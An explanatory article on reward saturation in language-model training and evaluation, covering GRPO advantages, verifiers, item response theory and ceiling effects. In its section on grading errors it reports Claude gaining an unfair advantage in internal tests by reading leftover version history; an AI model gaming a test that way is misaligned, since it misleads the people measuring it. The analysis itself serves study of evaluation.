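# Reward saturation: when automated grades and training rewards stop telling answers apart

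## What it means for a score or reward to saturate

A score saturates when nearly all the work being graded gets the top mark. The score then no longer separates good work from better work, although the differences may still be there. Teachers and survey designers have long known versions of this problem. It now matters in artificial intelligence too, because developers train language models on automated grades, and with some widely used training methods the models learn only from differences between those grades.

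Suppose a model samples eight answers to this problem: four positive numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* add up to 1; find the smallest possible value of 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 4/*c* + 16/*d*. All eight answers reach the correct value, 64, and a program that checks the final number gives each of them one point. The training method compares each answer's score with the average of the eight. Every score equals the average, so training makes none of the answers more or less likely.

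Yet solutions can reach 64 in different ways. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, print three solutions to this problem from three small models that they had trained differently. The first sets up the equations correctly, finds the four numbers (1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2) and uses a separate inequality to confirm that no value below 64 is possible. The second starts from wrong relations between the variables and gets 362.25, then reaches the lower bound of 64 and goes back to correct the derivation. The third has the right answer early, makes a mistake in a re-check and gets 203.5, describes this as "way less than 64", and reports 64 without resolving the confusion. A checker that reads only the last line gives all three full marks.

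The same thing happens among samples from a single model. Son and colleagues asked a model for the free-trade price of barley in a small country when the world price is one dollar a bushel. Two of the sampled answers correctly give one dollar. At that price, the country's buyers want three bushels and its farmers supply one, so the country must import two. One answer gets this right, but the other says the country exports two bushels.

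A correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. Son and colleagues took 100 problems that four small models, each trained by a different method, had all solved, and had people label the solutions without knowing which model wrote them. For the model trained in the standard way, 32 of the 100 correct answers rested on unresolved errors or too little support. A language model following the same written guideline put the figure at 42, so the exact number is uncertain. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) also compared rewards with separate checks of the intermediate steps and found that lucky guesses earned about as much as sound solutions.

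A score saturates with respect to a particular quality that someone cares about, and it may still be useful for another purpose. Someone who only wants the number 64, for example, has lost nothing here.

### Saturation and its neighbours

Researchers apply the word "saturated" to different objects. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a group of sampled answers that have all received the same maximum reward. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a problem when the model's chance of answering it correctly (its pass rate, written *p*) is close to 1. A problem with a pass rate of 0.95 is saturated in the second sense, but about one in three groups of eight answers to it will contain a wrong answer and so will not be saturated in the first sense. Both usages are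 relative to a model, so a problem that is too hard for one version may be saturated for the next.

Benchmarks are standard tests that developers use to compare whole models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only when the leading models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also near the highest level the benchmark allows in practice. If the leaders tie well below that level, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may still pull ahead. They also point out that saturation can be good news, because if the benchmark was a valid test, the models may have solved the task.

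That highest level can be below 100 percent, because some test sets contain broken tasks that nobody can pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines saturation as the point where a system passes all the solvable tasks.

A *ceiling effect* happens when a scale hides differences because it has no room above the level already reached. A survey whose top income bracket is "100,000 dollars or more" has one, since it puts the comfortable and the very rich in the same category. So does a dementia test given to healthy people. The Mini-Mental State Examination has a maximum of 30 points, and *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* explains that high-functioning adults may all score near it. Capping the scores also distorts the group's average and spread. Medical researchers often use a rule of thumb. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important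 change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older patients with spinal fractures, counts a ceiling effect as present when more than 15 percent of patients get the highest possible score. By that rule, a scale can have a ceiling effect while most scores are still well spread out, and saturation is the extreme form of the same effect.

In testing, *discrimination* is the ability of a score to separate items that differ in the quality it is meant to measure. According to ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms*, the probability of a right answer rises steeply within a narrow range of ability if a question discriminates sharply, and gradually over a wide range if it discriminates weakly. A sharply discriminating question can therefore be useless for a particular class. If every pupil's ability is above the narrow range, they all get it right, even if the question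 would separate the pupils in a weaker class well.

*Grade inflation* is a rise in scores without a matching rise in quality, a common complaint about university grades. Higher averages alone do not prove it, since the students may have improved. Inflation can also occur without saturation. If the average score for the same work rises from 50 to 60 out of 100, grades have inflated, but the scale still has plenty of room for higher scores.

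### Three causes behind the same column of grades

Suppose all eight grades in a column are 1. At least three situations could produce this result, and the person who has to fix it needs to know which one is the cause.

The task may have become too easy. A capable model asked eight times for 17 × 6 will probably answer 102 every time, by the same correct multiplication. The grades are accurate, but the answers hardly differ, so the sensible remedy is a harder question. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review start-up, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt, but the model had improved on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo built new tests for that kind of work, which showed the model's gains much more clearly.

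In the barley case, the scale is too coarse. Both answers give the right price, so a right-or-wrong scale scores them the same even though one confused imports with exports. A harder problem wouldn't address this, but a second criterion would help, such as a point for the direction of trade. Partial credit, which Anthropic recommends for tasks with several components, also makes a scale finer. For example, giving half a point to a support agent that verified the customer but failed to process the refund distinguishes it from agents that did neither. But this doesn't help when every answer already passes, because separating those answers requires distinctions above the pass mark.

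A lenient grader gives higher marks than the work deserves. Suppose a login page lets people in when they leave the password empty, and a developer wants a patch that rejects both empty and missing passwords. The test program tries only an empty password. Eight patches pass, but three of them still let in a visitor who sends no password at all. In this case, the developer should fix the test. If a grader becomes more lenient over time while the work stays the same, the result is grade inflation in the strict sense.

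Applying a remedy to the wrong kind of saturation does harm. Harder problems do not make a lenient grader stricter, and it may pass bad answers to those problems too. If a model gives eight equally good answers to a multiplication problem, a finer scale will mostly pick up incidental differences such as length or wording, and training will then reward those differences. If the model has mastered a task, a stricter grader can make the scores differ only by failing correct answers.

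Whether a grade is coarse or lenient depends on what people take it to mean. The full mark for the muddled solution is true but incomplete if it means "the final number is 64", and false if it means "this is a sound solution". Many arguments over whether a checker is at fault are about which meaning its users had in mind.

No statistic computed from the eight ones can settle the matter, so somebody has to read the answers. Anthropic advises reading many transcripts (the full records of what the system did) before trusting any score, and it has seen grading errors that raise scores as well as errors that lower them. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left over from earlier attempts. On CORE-Bench, another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…".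 After researchers fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive software set-up, it scored 95 percent, so the test was nearly exhausted even though faulty grading had made it look hard.

### From a grade to a change in the model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Reinforcement learning uses grades to change those probabilities, and one round works as follows.

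The developer supplies a *prompt*, such as the problem about the four numbers. The model answers it several times, and the answers usually differ because the model draws its tokens at random. Each complete answer is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group* of size *G*. Yang and colleagues use groups of 8, and Kim and colleagues use groups of 16. A *grader* gives each rollout a number, its *reward*. The training method turns the reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than some baseline. The *update* then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. The model then samples new rollouts, and the process repeats.

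Most of the work discussed so far uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the group itself. For rollout *i* with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how far they spread around the mean. In words: take the reward, subtract the group's average, and divide by the group's spread. Suppose six of eight rollouts are right and earn 1, and two are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, every numerator is zero. The spread is zero as well, and Kim and colleagues, like many others, add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the division still works and the advantage comes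 out as zero.

The usual form of the method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from a frozen reference copy. When the rewards tie, the limit has no effect because it applies only to terms multiplied by the advantage, which is zero. The penalty can still move the model, but it contains no information about which answer was better.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) identifies as a limitation. If a rollout contains a page of good reasoning but slips near the end and gets the wrong answer, the update makes the good reasoning less likely along with the slip. If the muddled solution that reaches 64 is in a group with one failure, all of its tokens get a positive advantage, including those in the botched re-check. A coarse grade can therefore mislead training well before the group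 saturates.

### Who or what does the grading

The simplest automated grader is a *verifier*, a program that marks an answer right or wrong by comparing it with a known result or by running tests. Training on these marks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiers are fast, inexpensive to run and reproducible. They are also brittle, as the case of 96.12 shows, and because they give only two marks, they can't score one correct answer higher than another.

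A *reward model* is a model trained to predict the quality of an answer with a numerical score. Its scores can take many values, so exact ties are much less likely than with a verifier. The formula above will turn a gap between 0.91 and 0.93 into advantages whether or not the gap reflects a real difference in quality.

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade answers. It can assess things no simple program can check, such as the tone of a reply, but its scores vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises calibrating it closely against human experts. A judge can grade *pointwise*, scoring each answer alone, or *pairwise*, choosing the better of two answers.

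Developers often give the judge a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria, sometimes with weights. In Anthropic's sample rubric for a customer-service refund, the criteria are that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on what its tools had returned. The number of possible scores depends on how the developer combines the criteria as well as on how many there are. Adding up the results gives a scale with several steps, while requiring every criterion to pass gives only a yes or no.

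### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematical argument can show what follows from a training rule, for example that equal rewards give zero advantages under GRPO, but not how often rewards are equal in practice or whether the model still had something to learn. Measuring how often requires observing real grading systems and training runs. Observation is weaker evidence about causes. For example, Akhtar and colleagues find more saturation among older benchmarks, but they treat age as a confounder because several of the categories they compare also differ in age. A controlled experiment changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so it is the best guide to whether a remedy works, at least for the models and data it used. Experiments still need repeating, because results can vary with the random seed. When Son and colleagues added a new reward to GRPO on their smaller model, one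 training run gained 6.0 percentage points over plain GRPO on average across five mathematics benchmarks. Repeating the comparison with two other seeds gave a gain of 0.1 points and a loss of 0.9.

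## How much information is left in a test that almost everyone passes

If 97 percent of candidates pass a test, the results are little help in ranking them but may still be very good for identifying the few bad ones. Psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological measurement, has tools for calculating how much of each kind of information remains. The same mathematics applies to a class answering one question and a language model attempting one prompt many times.

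An *item* is one question or task that a candidate either passes (1) or fails (0). If the pass rate is *p*, the variance of the mark is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest at a pass rate of 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.029 at a pass rate of 0.97.

Information theory offers another measure. An outcome with probability *q* carries $-\log_2 q$ bits, so rare outcomes carry more, and a fair coin toss carries exactly one bit. At a pass rate of 0.97, a failure carries about 5 bits and a pass about 0.04. But failures are so rare that the average over both outcomes, the *entropy*, is only 0.19 bits:

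$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Pass rate | Variance | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.97 | 0.029 | 0.04 | 5.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

The entropy of a mark is an upper limit on how much information it can give about an answer's quality, and the actual amount may be much lower. If a grader tossed a fair coin for each answer, each mark would have one bit of entropy but give no information about quality.

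### Where an item is most informative

*Item response theory* connects these quantities to ability. From the results of many candidates on many items, it estimates how able each candidate is and how each item behaves. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply its two-parameter model to language models:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the candidate's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time.

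The *item information* measures how much one answer helps to pin down *θ*. In this model it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

A small rise in ability changes the pass rate in proportion to the slope of the curve, *a* × *p*(1 − *p*). The random variation that hides this change has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Information is the squared slope divided by the variance, which leaves $a^2p(1-p)$. Near the ceiling, the slope and the variance shrink in the same proportion, but the slope is squared, so information falls.

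Information is therefore highest, at $a^2/4$, when the item's difficulty matches the candidate's ability. A much easier item gives little information because the candidate was almost certain to pass it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that doubling the discrimination, *a*, quadruples the information.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. With *a* = 1, a hundred items at a pass rate of 0.5 give a standard error of 0.2. At a pass rate of 0.97, a hundred items give 0.59, and reaching 0.2 would take about 860. This is why adaptive tests, which choose each item based on the answers so far, skip items a candidate would almost certainly pass, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains.

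A benchmark can look exhausted while some of its items are still informative. Hofmann and colleagues tested OLMo2-7B, an open language model, on the commonsense reasoning benchmark HellaSwag throughout its initial training. Over the last 30 percent of training, its accuracy on 500 random items fluctuated around the same level. When they instead chose 500 items to suit the model's current ability and estimated that ability, *θ*, from the answers, the estimate kept rising to the end. To compare how consistently the two measures rose over the whole run, they calculated each one's rank correlation with training time, which was 0.91 for random items and 0.99 for chosen ones. A steadier rise indicates a better measurement only if the model really was improving throughout.

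Choosing the items mattered more than the statistical scoring. Across six models and six benchmarks, with 50 items each, the average correlation was 0.62 for plain accuracy on random items. Estimating ability from random items raised it to 0.69, and choosing the items as well raised it to 0.86. But the method can't add difficulty that the benchmark lacks. Hofmann and colleagues note that items which none of their 102 calibration models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so a stronger model soon reaches items that the estimates can't rank by difficulty.

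Only a few of a test's items may be useful. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured how much information each item provides at the median model's ability level. On three safety benchmarks (AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio), the vast majority of items provided little information, and a small number of sharply discriminating items provided most of the total. On SimpleSafety, information was spread more evenly across items, and selecting items gave only a limited advantage.

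Harder items are not always better at telling models apart. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) compared the subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. College mathematics, abstract algebra and high-school mathematics were relatively difficult for the models in the study but had the lowest average discrimination, while high-school government and psychology had some of the highest. These values depend on the models tested, but they show why benchmark designers should check discrimination as well as difficulty.

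### Finding the few bad candidates

Tests have uses other than ranking candidates. Suppose a company receives 10,000 software patches, and 2 percent of them have a serious defect. Its test fails 80 percent of the defective patches and 1.4 percent of the sound ones.

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 137 | 9,663 | 9,800 |
| Total | 297 | 9,703 | 10,000 |

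About 97 percent of patches pass. Of those that fail, 54 percent are defective, compared with 0.4 percent of those that pass, so a failed patch is about 130 times as likely to be defective. The company starts with 0.14 bits of uncertainty about whether a given patch is defective, and the test result removes 0.07 bits on average, slightly more than half.

If only 2 percent of the patches are bad, a good screening test has to pass nearly all of them, so a high pass rate is not a defect. But the company learns nothing about which of the 9,703 passing patches is best. It would take experiments to find out whether rare failures are also a useful signal for training a model.

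### Telling two strong candidates apart

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two models with slightly different abilities is better. The *log-odds* of success are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). In the two-parameter model they equal *a*(*θ* − *b*), so a given gap in ability produces the same gap in log-odds on easy and hard items with the same discrimination. Log-odds are therefore a fair way to compare how much testing is needed at different pass rates.

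The usual approximation for the number of trials each model needs is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 mean that the comparison detects a real gap of the stated size 80 percent of the time and falsely shows a difference between two equal models 5 percent of the time.

Suppose two models differ in ability by 0.5 in log-odds. If the weaker model passes 50 percent of its trials, the stronger one passes 62.2 percent, and the developer needs about 250 trials of each to detect the difference. If the weaker model passes 97 percent, the stronger one passes 98.2 percent, and the developer needs about 2,750 trials of each, eleven times as many.

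The result depends on holding the gap in log-odds fixed. If the gap is instead fixed at 1.2 percentage points, detecting it takes about 2,750 trials near 97 percent but about 29,000 near 50 percent, because marks vary much more in the middle of the scale. Comparing ability near the ceiling takes many trials because differences in ability produce only very small differences in pass rate there. Someone who cares only about the pass rate, such as a firm that pays for each failure, needs fewer trials near the top to detect a given gap.

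Medical trials have the same problem. *Implications for post critical illness trial design*, a study of recovery after sepsis, reports that trials need more patients when there are floor and ceiling effects, meaning that many patients get the lowest or highest possible score. Surgeons use the Harris hip score to rate pain and function after hip operations. *The Harris hip score*, a systematic review, found that an average of 20 percent of patients across 59 groups had a perfect score, and concluded that the score is of limited use for comparing newer treatments.

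### Requiring success on every attempt

Small differences between success rates near 100 percent can matter a lot when a system has to succeed repeatedly. A model that succeeds 99 percent of the time has a 0.82 chance of completing 20 independent attempts without a failure ($0.99^{20}$). At 97 percent the chance is 0.54, which is 27 percentage points lower.

Evaluators of AI agents, which carry out tasks through a sequence of actions, use a metric usually written pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. The metric pass@*k* is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and it saturates much faster. A model that succeeds on half its attempts at a task has a pass@8 of 0.996.

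To estimate pass^*k* for a task, an evaluator can run *n* attempts, count the *c* successes, and work out what share of all possible sets of *k* attempts contains only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 19 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for five in a row is 0.75.

Repetition makes the gap between two models easier to see, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to measure it. By the formula in the previous section, a developer needs about 765 single attempts per model to tell 99 percent from 97 percent. If the developer records only whether each run of 20 was perfect, the comparison takes about 42 runs per model, or roughly 830 attempts. The total is slightly higher because a run with one failure gets the same mark as a run with five.

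The metric adds information when failures are uneven across tasks. Suppose two models both average 97 percent on a hundred tasks. One has a 3 percent chance of failing on any attempt at any task, while the other always fails the same three tasks and never fails the rest. For 20 attempts, the first has a pass^*k* of 0.54 and the second 0.97. A user who can avoid those three tasks would much prefer the second model. Nobody should calculate pass^*k* by raising an average over different tasks to the power *k*, because that would give 0.54 for both models.

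### How testers detect a ceiling

The simplest way to detect a ceiling effect is to measure the share of candidates with the highest possible score. The common limit of 15 percent goes back at least to McHorney and Tarlov, who assessed five general health surveys in *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice* (1995). A survey exceeded their standard if it had no floor or ceiling effects, met it if the effects were 15 percent or less, and failed if they were larger. McHorney and Tarlov gave no derivation for this limit, which they proposed for monitoring individual patients in a clinic. Other researchers have since applied it to studies of groups.

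The surveys McHorney and Tarlov examined often far exceeded the limit. On one set of charts, 66 percent of chronically ill patients had the best possible score for social functioning. They point out that a patient who starts with a perfect score cannot show improvement, and that a survey that asks only about severe problems may classify someone with milder ones as perfectly healthy. The second problem also affects screening, because passing a test is evidence only against the defects that the test can detect.

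Later work has kept the convention without justifying it any better. *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007) based its criteria, including one for floor and ceiling effects, on existing guidelines and consensus within the research group. *Calibrating ADL-IADL scales to improve measurement accuracy*, a review of scales for everyday activities such as washing and dressing, reports that some investigators prefer a limit of 10 percent. It also notes that a fifth of people aged 95 and over need no help with basic activities. A disability scale that gives many people the top score may therefore be accurate.

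Counting only perfect scores can also miss a ceiling. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* tested a questionnaire on patients' satisfaction with anti-clotting treatment. Only 10.3 percent had the maximum of 75 points, which is within the usual limit. But 43.1 percent scored above 69, too close to the top for the questionnaire to reliably detect an improvement in any one patient.

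The share of perfect scores also depends on the length of the test. If every candidate has a 97 percent chance of answering each item correctly, independently of the others, 74 percent will get a perfect score on a ten-item test but only 5 percent on a hundred-item test. Under the 15 percent rule, the short test would fail and the long one would pass, although the items are equally easy. The rule is therefore a poor guide to benchmarks with thousands of questions, because even a very strong model will miss a few.

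*Skewness* measures how lopsided a set of scores is. It is negative when most scores are near the top and a few are far below. A single item with a pass rate of 0.97 has a skewness of −5.5, and the total of a hundred such independent items has a skewness of −0.55. Skewness is easy to compute but ambiguous, because subtracting 30 points from every score leaves it unchanged even though the scores are then well below the maximum. Negative skewness can be a reason to examine the top of the scale, but it doesn't show by itself that the test has a ceiling.

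Teachers often use the *item discrimination index*, which is the pass rate of the strongest students minus that of the weakest, typically the top and bottom 27 percent by total score. An item with a pass rate of 0.5 can reach the maximum of 1. If the pass rate is 0.97, the index can't exceed 0.11, because the bottom group's pass rate is still 89 percent even when every failure falls in that group. Common rules of thumb set a minimum of 0.2 or 0.3, so a teacher who followed them would discard an item that perfectly identified the weakest 3 percent of the class.

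The most direct way to detect saturation is to calculate *test information* at the top of the scale, which is the sum of the item information for a candidate of high ability. It shows how precisely the test can measure the best candidates, which is usually what a tester wants to know, and it can be used before anyone gets a perfect score. Other measures compare only the leaders' results. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies one of these, a saturation index, to benchmarks. The index can be high even when the best score is well below the maximum.

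Estimates of test information depend on the fitted model. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) counted the benchmark items that gave almost no information (less than 0.0001) about models at each of five ability levels. These items were most common for the weakest and strongest models. This was partly because the calculation treated each item's estimated difficulty as exact, and averaging over the plausible difficulties largely avoided the near-zero values. The two calculations also ranked the items differently by information, with a correlation between rankings of +0.28 for a model at the 25th percentile of ability and −0.40 for one at the 75th. Very low information about the strongest models may therefore reflect uncertainty about the items as well as a real ceiling.

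### When a failure is the grader's mistake

These calculations assume that a failure reflects the quality of the answer. That assumption is less reliable when almost every answer passes, because even a small rate of grading errors can match the rate of real failures.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are bad, and the grader gives the wrong mark to 2 percent of answers at random. It fails 196 of the bad answers and 196 of the 9,800 good ones, so half of the failures are mistakes. This happens whenever the grader's error rate equals the share of bad answers. A perfect model would pass 98 percent of the time under this grader, and its chance of 20 passes in a row would be 67 percent.

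A failure is still useful evidence here, since it raises the chance that an answer is bad from 2 percent to 50 percent. But a developer needs more trials to compare models. Distinguishing a model that gives 99 percent sound answers from one that gives 98 percent takes about 5,650 trials of each with this grader, compared with about 2,300 with a perfect one.

If the errors are random, a second independent check helps a great deal. If another grader with the same error rate re-marks the 392 failures, it will again fail about 192 of the bad answers but only about 4 of the sound ones. But if the answer key is wrong, every check against it repeats the error. A strong model will then reliably fail because it gives the right answer, while a weaker one may match the wrong key by accident.

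Mislabelled questions tend to have low estimated discrimination, so item response theory can help to avoid them. Hofmann and colleagues checked their selections against a set of MMLU questions that other researchers had annotated for labelling errors. A random sample of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in a sample chosen for high information. Low discrimination doesn't prove that a label is wrong, so someone still has to read the suspect items. Near the ceiling, there are fewer failed answers to read. In the example above, they make up only 4 percent of the total.

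## What happens to the training update when most answers get full marks

A model learns little from an easy prompt for much the same reason that an examiner learns little about a strong student from an easy question. In both cases, the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of passing, limits what a pass/fail mark can contribute. In training, this factor comes from how the pass rate responds to a change in the model.

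### The gradient for a single prompt

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to a certain prompt. The pass rate *p* is the sum of these probabilities over all the correct answers. Training needs the *gradient* of *p*, written $\nabla p$, which is the direction of parameter change that raises *p* fastest. Its length shows how fast *p* rises. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

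$$\nabla p = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = p\,g_+$$

Here $g_+$ is the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over passing rollouts. Let $g_-$ be the same average over failing rollouts. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so their gradients cancel:

$$p\,g_+ + (1-p)\,g_- = 0$$

Now split $p\,g_+$ into two parts, $(1-p)\,p\,g_+$ and $p \cdot p\,g_+$. By the second equation, the $p\,g_+$ in the last part equals $-(1-p)\,g_-$. Substituting this gives

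$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

The bracketed term is the direction that makes passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely, and *p*(1 − *p*) is its weight. When *p* is close to 1, little probability remains to be moved from failing answers to passing ones, so the weight is small.

A real training run has to estimate this gradient from samples. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, compare two ways of doing so. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other rollouts in the group, and its estimate is unbiased. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which for a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Its update is therefore approximately

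$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the same weight.

| Pass rate | Weight without division by the spread | Weight with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.300 |
| 0.97 | 0.029 | 0.171 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.099 |

Dividing by the spread slows the fall in the weight but doesn't stop it. As the pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.97, the weight falls by a factor of 2.9 with the division and 8.6 without it.

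The division also changes what the training maximizes. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the simplest method, which gives each pass a weight of 1 and each failure 0, maximizes the average pass rate, while GRPO maximizes something close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues reach the same function, apart from a factor of 2. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 0.97 to 1 increases this function almost six times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.53. GRPO thus puts more emphasis on the last few failures than maximizing the average pass rate would.

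Other objectives instead reduce the influence of nearly solved prompts. If a developer trains for pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, the gradient of the pass rate is multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where *p* is the pass rate. For *k* = 8, this factor is 0.06 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about two ten-billionths at 0.97, so prompts at the higher rate have practically no influence on the update.

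Developers can't make up for a small gradient by taking larger steps, because larger steps also magnify the random error in the estimate. If $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ has about the same typical size for passing and failing answers, the variance of the estimate from *G* rollouts is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*G*, and the squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to *G* × *p*(1 − *p*). This has the same form as the item information of a test. By this measure, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.97 needs about 69 rollouts to give as clear a direction as 8 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5.

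### Groups without a single failure

If rollouts are independent, the chance that all *G* of them pass is $p^G$.

| Pass rate | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.97 | 78% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Kim and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per problem and treated a problem as saturated if its pass rate was above 15/16. At exactly 15/16, a group of 16 rollouts contains one failure on average, but 36 percent of groups contain none. They trained a small model on 2,147 problems that it had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. If those counts reflect the true pass rates, between 41 and 88 percent of the groups for such a problem would contain no failures at the start of training. The model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks went from 40.6 to 40.7 percent. Training on the same number of problems with pass rates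 near one half raised it to 44.0 percent, but those problems came from a harder data set, so pass rate was not the only difference between the two runs.

Larger groups make all-pass groups rarer, but they don't yield more failures per rollout. At a pass rate of 0.97, 64 rollouts contain 1.9 failures on average, whether they form one group or eight. Without division by the spread, the average update is nearly the same for any group size. It equals the true gradient times (*G* − 1)/*G*, which is seven eighths of the true gradient for a group of eight. The zero updates from all-pass groups offset the large updates from groups that contain a failure. At this pass rate, a group with seven passes and one failure gives, on average, 3.8 times the true gradient.

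Dividing by the spread upsets this balance. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the average GRPO update for a group with *S* passes. It points in the direction of the true gradient, and its length is the true length multiplied by

$$\frac{\sqrt{S(G-S)}}{G\,p(1-p)}$$

At a pass rate of 0.97, the multiplier is 11.4 for a group of eight with one failure and zero for a group with none. Averaging over every possible number of passes gives the bracket $(g_+ - g_-)$ a weight of 0.074, less than half of the 0.171 in the large-group formula. The weight rises to 0.101 for groups of 16 and 0.152 for groups of 64. At a pass rate of 0.5, the weight for groups of eight is 0.464, close to the large-group value of 0.5. With groups of eight, the average GRPO update therefore has 6.3 times as much weight at a pass rate of 0.5 as at 0.97, compared with 2.9 times in the large-group formula.

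In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) model the average reward during training as a damped spring that settles towards a resting point. To leading order in their model, the group size *G* doesn't affect the average path, only the noise around it, whose variance is proportional to 1/*G*. They trained three models with two group sizes each, and the average reward curves agreed with this prediction. However, the spread of rewards within groups still depended on group size in a way the spring model doesn't capture. Their derivation also uses a large-group approximation. The arithmetic above implies that this approximation is least accurate when the average reward is near its maximum, because a group of ordinary size then often contains no failures.

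### What one failure does to the update

Suppose seven of eight rollouts pass. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so GRPO gives each pass an advantage of +0.38 and the failure −2.65. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives +0.125 and −0.875.

| Passes in group | GRPO: pass | GRPO: failure | Dr. GRPO: pass | Dr. GRPO: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
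| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.063 | −0.938 |
| 63 of 64 | +0.13 | −7.94 | +0.016 | −0.984 |

The exact numbers depend on how the software calculates the standard deviation. *SPPO* (2026) uses *G* − 1 instead of *G*, which changes the GRPO advantages to +0.35 and −2.47 when seven of eight answers pass.

The advantages in every row add up to zero, so a single failure carries as much weight as all the passes combined. This makes sense when the failure is a real mistake. The passing answers mostly repeat what the model already does, and lowering the probability of the failed answer will usually help because nearly all the alternatives are correct.

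When the grader's random errors are as common as bad answers, half of the answers marked as failures are sound, and each is likely to receive one of the largest advantages in the batch, in the wrong direction. Under GRPO, the weight of a lone failure grows with the square root of the group size. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, never gives it a weight above 1. Developers who aren't sure of their grader therefore have a reason to prefer Dr. GRPO when most answers get full marks, although the model also learns less from real failures.

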